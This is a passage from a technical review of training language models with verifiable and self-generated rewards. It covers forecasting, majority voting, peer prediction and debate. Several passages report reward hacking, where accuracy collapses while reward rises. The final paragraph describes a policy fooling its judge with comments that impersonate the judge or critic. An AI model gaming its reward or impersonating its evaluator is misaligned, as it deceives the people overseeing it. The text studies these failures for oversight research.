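The crowd's forecasts were still better than the trained policy's. The policy typically assigned the actual outcome about two thirds as much probability as the crowd did, up from just under half before training.

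Ye and colleagues then tested how much of the gain came from better searching. They saved the articles that the original and trained models had found and gave them to models that could not search. The trained model's articles improved each of these models' Brier scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better, and with no articles it scored 0.035 better. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, and part of it from better default estimates.

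In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained a policy to search, using 2,113 Polymarket questions. They blocked prediction-market sites, removed text dated after the forecast, and had a language model screen the rest. They report that the policy beat every frontier model they tested, with a Brier score of 0.254 on 265 test questions, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. But always answering 50% would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. The questions were hard, because they kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, yet the crowd scored 0.189 on them. Training did reduce the policy's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raise the proportion of questions it answered from 79% to nearly 100%.

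A good score on one question is weak evidence of good reasoning. In June 2026, a forecasting policy was asked whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The leak filter rejected the pages it tried to open, and it searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign as if he had yet to win the election. It put the chance of a meeting at 20%. No meeting took place, so the forecast received an excellent Brier score of 0.04. In training, that score would reinforce the outdated reasoning.

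### Delay, scarce questions and unclear outcomes

The answers to forecasting questions become known as events happen, without human labelling, and models can learn a good deal from them. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Qwen3-32B this way improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. But the supply of suitable questions is limited, because the event must happen after the model's training data ends and before the designer needs the reward. A newer model's training data may already contain the answers to last year's questions.

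*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 questions a day about future events, stores the policy's forecasts and computes the rewards when the events resolve. This largely avoids the leakage problem. However, a question about 2036 yields no reward for ten years, by which time the designer will have replaced the model. Live training therefore favours short-term questions, and skill at these may not extend to long-term ones.

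In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) increased the supply of forecasting questions by having language models write them from old news articles. The answers are names and places instead of yes or no, because a policy with poor reasoning can guess a yes-or-no answer correctly half the time. One question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, with the answer to be taken from the official parliamentary announcement.

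The models produced about 745,000 questions from about 248,000 articles, and 52,183 (7%) passed the filters. A second model rejected 60% of the original questions, mostly because the article did not settle the answer clearly. Over 40% of the questions selected after this step gave the answer away, so the model rewrote them or a final check removed them. When Chandak and colleagues trained the policy on questions that still contained these leaks, it became worse at forecasting.

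Unclear wording in a question causes a specification error. In the question about Trump and Iran, someone has to decide whether a phone call or a meeting between envoys counts. A policy may make a sensible forecast about the event most readers have in mind and still lose reward because the rules define the event differently.

Leakage can also affect the test of a trained model. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic describes training gpt-oss-120b. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where 0 means always saying 50% and 100 means perfect foresight, which put it slightly above the best general models in the comparison. But the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, within the period the training questions covered (August 2024 to December 2025). A training question about a government's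 actions in October can reveal who won the election in May. The model had not seen the test questions themselves, but its gain is weaker evidence of foresight than if the test questions had all come after the training period.

Even a perfectly trained policy is limited by the information in its inputs. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, 2026) found that a trained model, a frontier model and a statistical estimator reached the same Brier score from the same inputs. The market still scored slightly better, which Singh attributes to live information from the game in progress that none of the three had.

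### Theories whose tests take centuries

The history of astronomy suggests that RLVR would work less well in science than in programming, even though experiments test scientific claims. In the third century BC, Aristarchus of Samos proposed that the Earth travels around the Sun. If it does, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. Nobody could see a shift, which counted against the idea. The shift is real but smaller than one arcsecond (1/3600 of a degree) even for the nearest stars. Friedrich Bessel first measured it successfully in 1838, so a reward based on this test would have penalised the better theory for about two thousand years.

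Rewarding accurate predictions would not have favoured the Sun-centred theory when Copernicus revived it in 1543. His system predicted the planets' positions no better than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one, which astronomers had refined for centuries. It was not clearly simpler either. Copernicus insisted on uniform circular motion, so he gave up a device that had let Ptolemy approximate the planets' elliptical paths, and he needed extra small circles to compensate. The Sun-centred theory became much more accurate only after Johannes Kepler introduced ellipses in the early 1600s. A policy rewarded for accuracy in 1543 would probably have learned to improve Ptolemy's system.

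Copernicus's theory did have the clear advantage of explaining why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, as a natural result of the Earth's own motion. It also implied that Venus should show a full set of phases like the Moon's, and Galileo observed them in 1610. But Tycho Brahe had proposed that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. His system implied the same phases, so the observation counted against Ptolemy's system without deciding between Brahe's and Copernicus's.

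Rewarding a successful prediction can also reinforce an approach that fails in other cases. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there in 1846. Mercury's orbit also deviated from Newton's theory, so astronomers looked for another hidden planet, which they named Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein explained the deviation in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Rewarding a policy for predicting Neptune could have trained it to attribute such deviations to hidden planets, and therefore to propose Vulcan.

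Scientists accepted that the Earth moves well before the most direct test of it succeeded in 1838. Newton had explained the planets' orbits and falling objects with the same law in 1687, and in the 1720s James Bradley discovered a different effect of the Earth's motion on starlight. Indirect evidence and good judgement can therefore settle a question long before the most direct test. But nobody has written this judgement down as a rule a program could apply. A rubric could reward simplicity and breadth of explanation, but a judge using it in 1543 might well have marked Copernicus down for his extra circles.

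Training on past theories, as forecasters train on past events, would not help much. Major changes of theory are rare, and the training data of any current language model includes how they turned out.

A designer can still reward narrower results. It can take days or weeks, instead of centuries, to establish whether a molecule binds to a protein or whether one alloy is stronger than another. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) describes an even faster case. The policy receives two versions of a program for a graphics processor and predicts how much faster one is than the other, and the reward depends on the measured running times. These measurements are quick and repeatable, and they do not require agreement on a theory of what makes programs fast. However, the training data left out versions that failed to run.

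Many scientific tasks have this form, and policies trained on them could save a great deal of laboratory time. Doing well at them may require more than general scientific ability, since *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) concludes that models good at scientific reasoning are not reliably good at forecasting. A policy that predicts results well may also be unable to choose the better theory. Ptolemy's followers could predict next year's planetary positions quite well, and a reward for doing so would have given them no reason to abandon their Earth-centered model.

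## Rewards from the model's own agreement

When there is no answer key, formal statement or future event to check against, a designer can still sample many responses to the same question from the policy. If the responses often give the same answer, that answer has a fair chance of being right, because there are usually many different ways to be wrong. Some researchers therefore reward the policy for matching the majority answer. Others reward the policy's confidence, or search for the set of answers that are most consistent with each other. All these methods use only information already in the model.

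### Majority voting

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions without showing it the answers. The model writes 64 responses to a question, a program extracts the final answers, and the most common one becomes the label. A response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the responses.

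The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after training. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA-Diamond is the multiple-choice science test described earlier.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
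| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

A trained model can exceed the accuracy of its original majority vote, even though the vote supplies the training labels. On another mathematics test, the average accuracy of a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original vote. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much with majority-vote labels as it did when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the same questions with the correct answers.

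Some of this improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 25.9% on the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 22.3% on the hardest, so difficulty can't explain most of its failures. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and it may often have reached the 3,072-token limit before giving an answer. After training, its responses to those problems averaged 624 tokens, and 71.2% were correct.

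### Correct rewards from a wrong label

The vote is often wrong on hard questions. Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a question whose right answer is A. Two give the wrong answer B, one gives A, and the other five each give a different wrong answer. B wins the vote and becomes the label.

| Answer | Number | Reward from the vote | Correct reward | Advantage from the vote | Correct advantage |
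|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (wrong) | 2 | 1 | 0 | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| A (right) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | +2.65 |
| Others (wrong) | 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.38 |

Five of the eight rewards are correct, because a wrong answer other than B gets the same reward whether the label is A or B. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its labels were right, but 92% of its rewards were. Its most common answers made up only 16.6% of its responses, so few responses matched a wrong label.

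However, 92% is only slightly better than the score of a verifier that rejects every answer. The model was right only 12.9% of the time, so such a verifier would have been correct about 87% of the time, and the policy would have learned nothing from it. In the example, the three incorrect rewards do disproportionate harm because the update strengthens B and weakens A. The useful learning has to come from questions where the vote is right, though good habits learned on them may carry over to other questions.

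Lucky hits also require many possible wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, a wrong label makes every reward wrong, because each response either matches the label or gives the right answer. GPQA-Diamond offers only four options, which may help explain why the gains there were small. Answers in ordinary language are hard to count. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that groups responses by meaning and rewards each according to the size of its group. For the question about why ice floats, differently worded correct explanations could then raise each other's rewards, but so could differently worded versions of the same mistake.

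### Rewarding confidence

Intuitor, a method from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), replaces the vote with the policy's certainty about each next token. If response y has |y| tokens, its reward is

r(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σ_t D_KL(U ‖ π(· | x, y_<t)),

where U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability and D_KL measures how far the policy's distribution is from U. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, probabilities of 50% and 50% would score 0, 90% and 10% would score 0.51, and 99% and 1% would score 1.61. The score stays the same if the two tokens swap places, so it measures confidence without regard to which token is right.

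*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports that Intuitor matched GRPO with an answer key in mathematics and sometimes did better on other tasks, such as programming. Later comparisons were less favourable. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested them on nine benchmarks. On average, self-certainty scored 3 to 6 points below training with an answer key, and it scored below majority voting on all three models.

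Other measures of confidence are easier to exploit. If the reward is the probability of the whole response, longer responses earn less, as longer reference answers did with VeriFree, so the policy learns to write very short responses. Rewards that average certainty over the tokens remove this incentive, but the policy can raise the average by repeating predictable text. He et al. observed both kinds of collapse. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty declined more slowly.

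### Finding labels that fit together

Majority voting treats each question separately. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) instead looks for a set of labels across many questions in which each label is predictable from the others. Suppose the task is to mark solutions to math problems as correct or incorrect. If two solutions to the same problem give the answers 12 and 15, they cannot both be correct, and a solution that resembles others marked correct should probably get the same mark.

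In the version for large datasets, a pretrained model labels every example, and a program resolves contradictions by keeping the more probable labels. It then splits the data into parts. For each part, the program trains a copy of the model on the labels in the other parts, has that copy relabel the remaining part, and resolves any new contradictions. After several rounds, the labels should be easier to predict from one another. Designers can then use them to train the model or a judge, as they would use human labels.

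*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation of why this can work. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the model gives to all its answers. A set of answers with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits to describe, so a set with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. The most coherent set is therefore the one with the shortest description according to the pretrained model, and choosing it should rule out many arbitrary patterns. The paper reports that methods of this kind have matched training on correct labels.

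But a false pattern can also have a short description. If a model can predict what most people believe better than what is true, the most predictable set of labels may match popular opinion. Philosophers have long raised a similar objection to the coherence theory of truth, since a consistent set of beliefs can still be false.

### Sharpening and collapse

He and colleagues analyse what happens when the reward comes only from the policy. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current policy. The policy that maximises the reward minus this penalty has a new probability p′ that satisfies

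p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p).

If the factor e^(1/β) is 2, an answer that starts at 25% rises to 40%, then 57%, 73% and 84% over four rounds. In practice, a single update produces only part of the increase the formula gives. The formula applies equally to right and wrong answers. If the majority answer never changes, the policy eventually gives it every time. He et al. call this sharpening, and show that the other rewards they study also favour outputs that are already likely under the model.

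To observe this directly, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its original answer. On the other three, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong.

However, training on one problem can carry over to others. In a further test, the model trained separately on six problems where the reward usually favoured a wrong response. Each time, it learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. This may be how test-time training did better than the original vote, since better reasoning on some questions can change the majority answer on others.

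The gains did not last on a larger dataset of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Majority voting initially matched training with an answer key, but then the policy's answers increasingly agreed with one another while its accuracy fell. He et al. tried many settings, and even the most stable ones led to collapse after about 1,000 steps. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the accuracy of the policy's responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its reward rose.

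Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, but training on 512 or more always led to reward hacking. He et al. suggest that a policy can become more confident in a few answers without changing much overall. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the success of test-time training there is weak evidence about large-scale training.

Average scores can also hide losses on individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked problems across three models. They classified 21.6% as degraded and only 0.7% as newly learned, while another 44.5% were right from the start and stayed right. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, they classified 53.8% as degraded, even though the model's score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If the model had ended up always getting the degraded problems wrong,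 it could have scored at most 46.2%, so it must still have solved some of them at least some of the time, unless the 52.1% was measured earlier in training.

The right answer often disappeared early. Of Llama's responses to these MATH-500 problems, 41.1% were correct while the majority answer was still changing frequently, but only 3.3% were correct after it settled. Lin and colleagues therefore reduce rewards while the vote is unstable, give a small reward to common minority answers, and skip some updates on problems where the majority answer settled after competing with others. On four mathematics tests, this raised Llama's average from 24.1% with ordinary majority voting to 29.2%, and Qwen3-4B's from 57.6% to 59.7%. The method protects a right answer that is still in the minority, but it can't identify which minority answer is right.

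Sampling more responses doesn't solve this problem either. If a policy gives answer B with a probability of 40% and answer A with 30%, a larger sample makes B more likely to be the most common answer.

### Random rewards that raise scores

In one experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly every majority answer was wrong. Training on these problems still improved the model's scores on two other mathematics tests. The gain can hardly have come from correct labels, so it is unclear how much the reward matters.

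*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper, reported an extreme case in which the rewards were random. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. The Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions were newer.

If a coin toss decides each reward, a response's expected advantage is zero whatever it contains, so random rewards should have no effect on average. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping, the limit that GRPO places on each update. Suppose the limit is a 20% change in a token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.1 can rise to 0.12 before the limit applies. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, so clipping restricts only its decreases.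 Random updates would then tend to make common tokens more common. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in the style of code, and strengthening this habit could improve its answers.

Contamination is a rival explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so it had probably seen many of them before. Only correct rewards produced stable gains on a benchmark without this contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random, incorrect and format-only rewards can prompt the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

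*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of clipping. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it argues that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, which depend on the model's strength and also occur outside the Qwen family. The paper also points out that one earlier experiment left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to such details, so a different prompt can substantially change the score before training, and therefore the apparent gain.

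More recent evidence suggests that the prompt also contributes. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with a request to solve a mathematics problem. Such a request can elicit useful behaviour, which random updates may then strengthen by chance.

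Each of these explanations may be right for some models and tests, but the experiments differ in too many ways to separate them. The dispute also casts doubt on the best-known result for majority voting, which used Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024. Gupta and Joshi warn that contamination could invalidate every result from this model on that test and on MATH-500. The improvement in Llama-3.1-8B from 48.6% to 63.7% is harder to dismiss, because Llama had gained little from random rewards. Repeating the same experiment with random rewards would show more clearly how much majority voting contributes.

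### A little outside checking

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that wrong labels were the main cause of collapse in their experiments. Training remained stable when they removed the questions whose majority answer was wrong. Finding these questions normally requires an answer key, so they asked whether correct labels for a fifth of the problems would be enough.

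The choice of problems mattered a great deal. When Wang and colleagues bought labels at random, training still collapsed. They propose choosing problems by the distance between two lists of advantages:

s = ‖A_correct − A_vote‖,

where A_correct uses the right answer and A_vote uses the majority answer. If the vote is right, s is 0. In the earlier group of eight, s is about 4.4. If none of the eight responses had been right, the correct advantages would all be zero and s would be about 2.8. If four responses had given B and three had given A, s would be about 5.3. Labels are therefore most valuable when the policy often finds the right answer but a wrong one wins the vote.

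Calculating s requires the label, so their method trains two small classifiers to estimate s beforehand from features such as response length and how the answers are split. It keeps the majority label where this seems reliable, obtains labels for the most valuable of the remaining problems and drops the rest. With labels for 20% of the problems, the method beat majority voting across several models and closed much of the gap with training on a full answer key.

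Chen and colleagues check the majority answer with the system mentioned earlier, which translates answers into formal language and tries to prove them in Lean. If the proof succeeds, responses with that answer earn a reward. The table gives average accuracy on the nine benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
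| Majority vote | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Majority vote checked in Lean | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Answer key | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

If no proof is found, the method penalises the majority answer slightly and favours the more common answers among the rest. In the group of eight, the other six answers are all different, so none is favoured. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a tiny penalty gives each B answer an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others +0.58. This encourages the policy to explore, but it strengthens the five other wrong answers as much as A. It also penalises correct majority answers that the system fails to prove.

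The results match those of an answer key, but one comparison raises doubts. In a variant of the method, responses that matched the majority answer earned the reward even when Lean had not verified that answer. The proof then does not affect the reward, so the variant should be equivalent to ordinary majority voting. Yet it scored 28.3% on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 34.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, well below the 32.6% and 41.4% in the table for majority voting. Unless the set-ups differed in some other way, the results must vary considerably between training runs. These gaps are larger than the improvement from checking the vote in Lean.

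A less reliable check can also help. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks responses with an outside tool before the vote, so that a popular wrong answer is less likely to gain support each round. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the responses the tool accepted were correct. Giving these responses more weight still beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. Excluding the rejected responses made the results worse.

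These methods reduce the need for labels on questions that someone could have labeled, or whose answers Lean or another tool can check. Correct labels are not available for questions that nobody can answer.

### Paying models to predict one another

Economists faced a similar problem when they wanted honest reviews but could not check them. Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, rewards a report for how well it predicts another person's report. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the idea to language models. If two models have separate evidence about the same fact, an honest and informative answer from one should help predict the other's answer.

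Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and two models each receive a clue that is right 80% of the time. The clues err independently. If one model's clue indicates that the claim is true, the chance that the other's does too is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The designer turns a report of "true" into a forecast that the other model will report "true" with a probability of 0.68, and a report of "false" into a forecast of 0.32. The Brier score then measures the forecast against the other model's report, so the designer doesn't need to know whether the claim is true. If the other model is honest, the expected penalty is 0.22 for an honest report and 0.35 for a lie. Neither model can gain by lying while the other is honest, so honesty is an equilibrium.

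The guarantee assumes that the clues are informative, that each model expects the other to be honest, and that the designer knows how the clues are related, which is needed to calculate 0.68. Even then, honesty may not be the equilibrium with the highest reward. If both models always say "true", each has a penalty of only 0.10. Reinforcement learning could lead them to do this, because it strengthens whatever behavior gets more reward.

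A version that uses many questions removes this incentive by rewarding agreement on the same question and subtracting agreement between answers to unrelated questions. Honest models would receive an average reward of 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, while models that always said "true" would get 1 − 1 = 0.

This still does not help when the models share a source of error. Suppose both have learned what most websites say about each claim, and the websites support half the claims. If both models repeat the popular view, they always agree on the same question and agree half the time on unrelated ones, so their reward is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. That is nearly three times the reward for reporting their own evidence, even if the websites are often wrong.

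Another form of peer prediction can sometimes overcome a mistaken majority. Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then favours answers that are more common than predicted. Suppose 60% of respondents think Sydney is the capital of Australia and 40% correctly say Canberra. Those who know the answer may expect many others to choose Sydney, while those who choose Sydney may hardly think of Canberra. If respondents predict on average that only 25% will say Canberra, its 40% share is higher than predicted, so the method favours it. This requires a minority who know better, so the method can't detect the mistake if everyone believes the answer is Sydney.

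*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* argues that peer prediction can resist deception by stronger models, which would be useful when no judge knows enough to detect it. But this resistance does not protect against unintentional errors that the models share. Language models learn from much of the same text, and Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models acting as judges made such similar errors that their votes were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

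## Debate before a weaker judge

Rewarding models for agreeing reinforces any mistake they share. Debate instead rewards one model for exposing the errors in another's answer. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for a person to judge directly.

In the simplest version, two players see a question, each choose and state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. A judge less capable than the players reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and training makes winning statements more likely. The players may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as a hypothesis to test.

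"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this one line of argument about the two places, but it should be enough to decide between them if each player always makes the strongest reply available.

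### What a weak judge can settle in theory

To make the idea precise, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a program H that can only do quick checks. With one player, H can settle questions in the class NP, whose positive answers come with evidence that is easy to check. For example, a player can show that a number has a factor in a certain range by naming the factor, and H only has to divide. With two players, the first wins on question q if

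∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

This means the first player has an opening statement that lets it answer whatever the second player replies, at every turn, until H accepts. If both players play perfectly, such a debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes is one of these problems. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to give separate counts for 1–50 and 51–100 that add up to 26. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob points to that half. She divides it again, and after about seven rounds she is defending a claim about a single number, such as that 91 is prime. The judge only has to check her addition in each round and, at the end, that 91 = 7 × 13. A range up to a billion would take about 30 rounds.

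Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels of each image and identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. However, the lying player could only choose real pixels, whereas a language model can invent evidence.

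### Arguments that hide their flaw

In the primes example, Bob wins only if he knows which half Alice has miscounted. The theory assumes players with unlimited computing power, which no trained model has. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued about physics questions under similar rules. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

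For example, Alice might claim that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test can show that she is wrong without finding a factor. But she can split the possible factors into two ranges and claim that neither contains one. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to find a factor, and no known method can do this in a reasonable time.

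A judge might learn to distrust this trick. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. If one step in 1,000 is false, checking ten steps at random misses it 99% of the time. Whether or not the argument is honest, the judge sees a long argument in which every checked step seems right, and an opponent who insists it contains a mistake. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify only arguments that are short enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to still hold despite a few.

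### Protocols that do not require finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest player can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a liar who has far more available. However, the players have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large change to a program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works.

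A later protocol avoids this by letting Bob express uncertainty. In the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the last round, a person decides whether the remaining subclaim is true (z = 1) or false (z = 0). If Bob's probability was p, Alice's reward for that round is

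a(z − p),

where a is +1 if she said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high".

Suppose Alice's argument has 20 subclaims, one is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.95. If Alice picks one and says "too low", she gains 0.05 with probability 0.95 and loses 0.95 with probability 0.05, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain from saying "too high" is also zero. Alice therefore gains nothing by hiding the flaw, and Bob no longer has to find it.

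Bob can also hurt honest arguments by casting doubt on many true subclaims at once. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Removing that majority would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A proof with 20 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 20, because a 5% chance of error in each step could add up to certainty that one of them fails.

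The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d levels of subclaims. With three levels, this is 1/256 when ρ is 4 but 1/160,000 when ρ is 20, and a reward that small would be very hard to detect in training. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects even a true claim. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and corrected.

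The theory has rarely been tested in practice. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, describe the first complete implementation of a prover-estimator game with reinforcement learning, on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Google DeepMind's training experiment

Most earlier experiments with language models used debate to help a judge choose between answers, without training the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on a reading-comprehension task, and the judge became more accurate. But each debater had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, so the training did not teach the model to choose better answers.

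In August 2026, Google DeepMind published an experiment that did train the policy's own answers, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge supplies the reward. The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both sides of the debate. As Alice, it solves a competition-style mathematics problem. As Bob, it sees her solution and writes a short critique. Both players can first reason in private.

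The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It reads the problem, the solution and the critique, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If a fraction r of the votes favour Alice, she receives a reward of r and Bob receives 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give her 0.75 and him 0.25. Training updates the policy in both roles but never changes the judge.

The judge by itself could solve 66.7% of the validation problems, which were kept out of training. The policy's accuracy started slightly below this and soon exceeded it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of training. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run with ordinary RLVR. In a baseline without Bob, the judge voted on Alice's solution alone.

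| Training | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Debate | 74.74% |
| RLVR with an answer key | 77.30% |

RLVR beat the judge alone by 4.67 percentage points, and debate beat the judge alone by 2.11 points. Debate therefore achieved about 45% (2.11/4.67) of the improvement that RLVR gained from having an answer key.

This percentage is uncertain because it is the ratio of two small differences. If debate's accuracy were 73.69%, the lower end of its 95% interval, with the other figures unchanged, the recovered share would be 23%. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat several responses to the same problem as independent. The debate figure combines four runs with different settings, the baseline combines three, and the RLVR figure comes from only one.

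### Why accuracy late in training matters more

The table gives each method's peak accuracy, which Kenton and colleagues identified using the answer key. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after the peak while the reward kept rising, but with debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps. As with the rubric judges, a designer who saw only the reward would not know when to stop training. It is therefore fairer to compare the policies after long training, when debate's advantage was larger than two points.

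To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge's verdicts are always right and 0 if they are unrelated to correctness. If TP and TN count the judge's correct acceptances and rejections, and FP and FN count its false positives and false negatives, the coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

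The table uses invented figures for 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct, to show how reward and reliability can move in opposite directions.

| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 65 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 10 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Average reward | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.63 | 0.25 |

Alice's reward rises even though she solves no more problems than before. In the actual baseline, the coefficient declined steadily, but with debate it stayed stable for much longer.

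In the baseline version, which had no Bob, Alice fooled the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice did not develop these tricks in the debate runs, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

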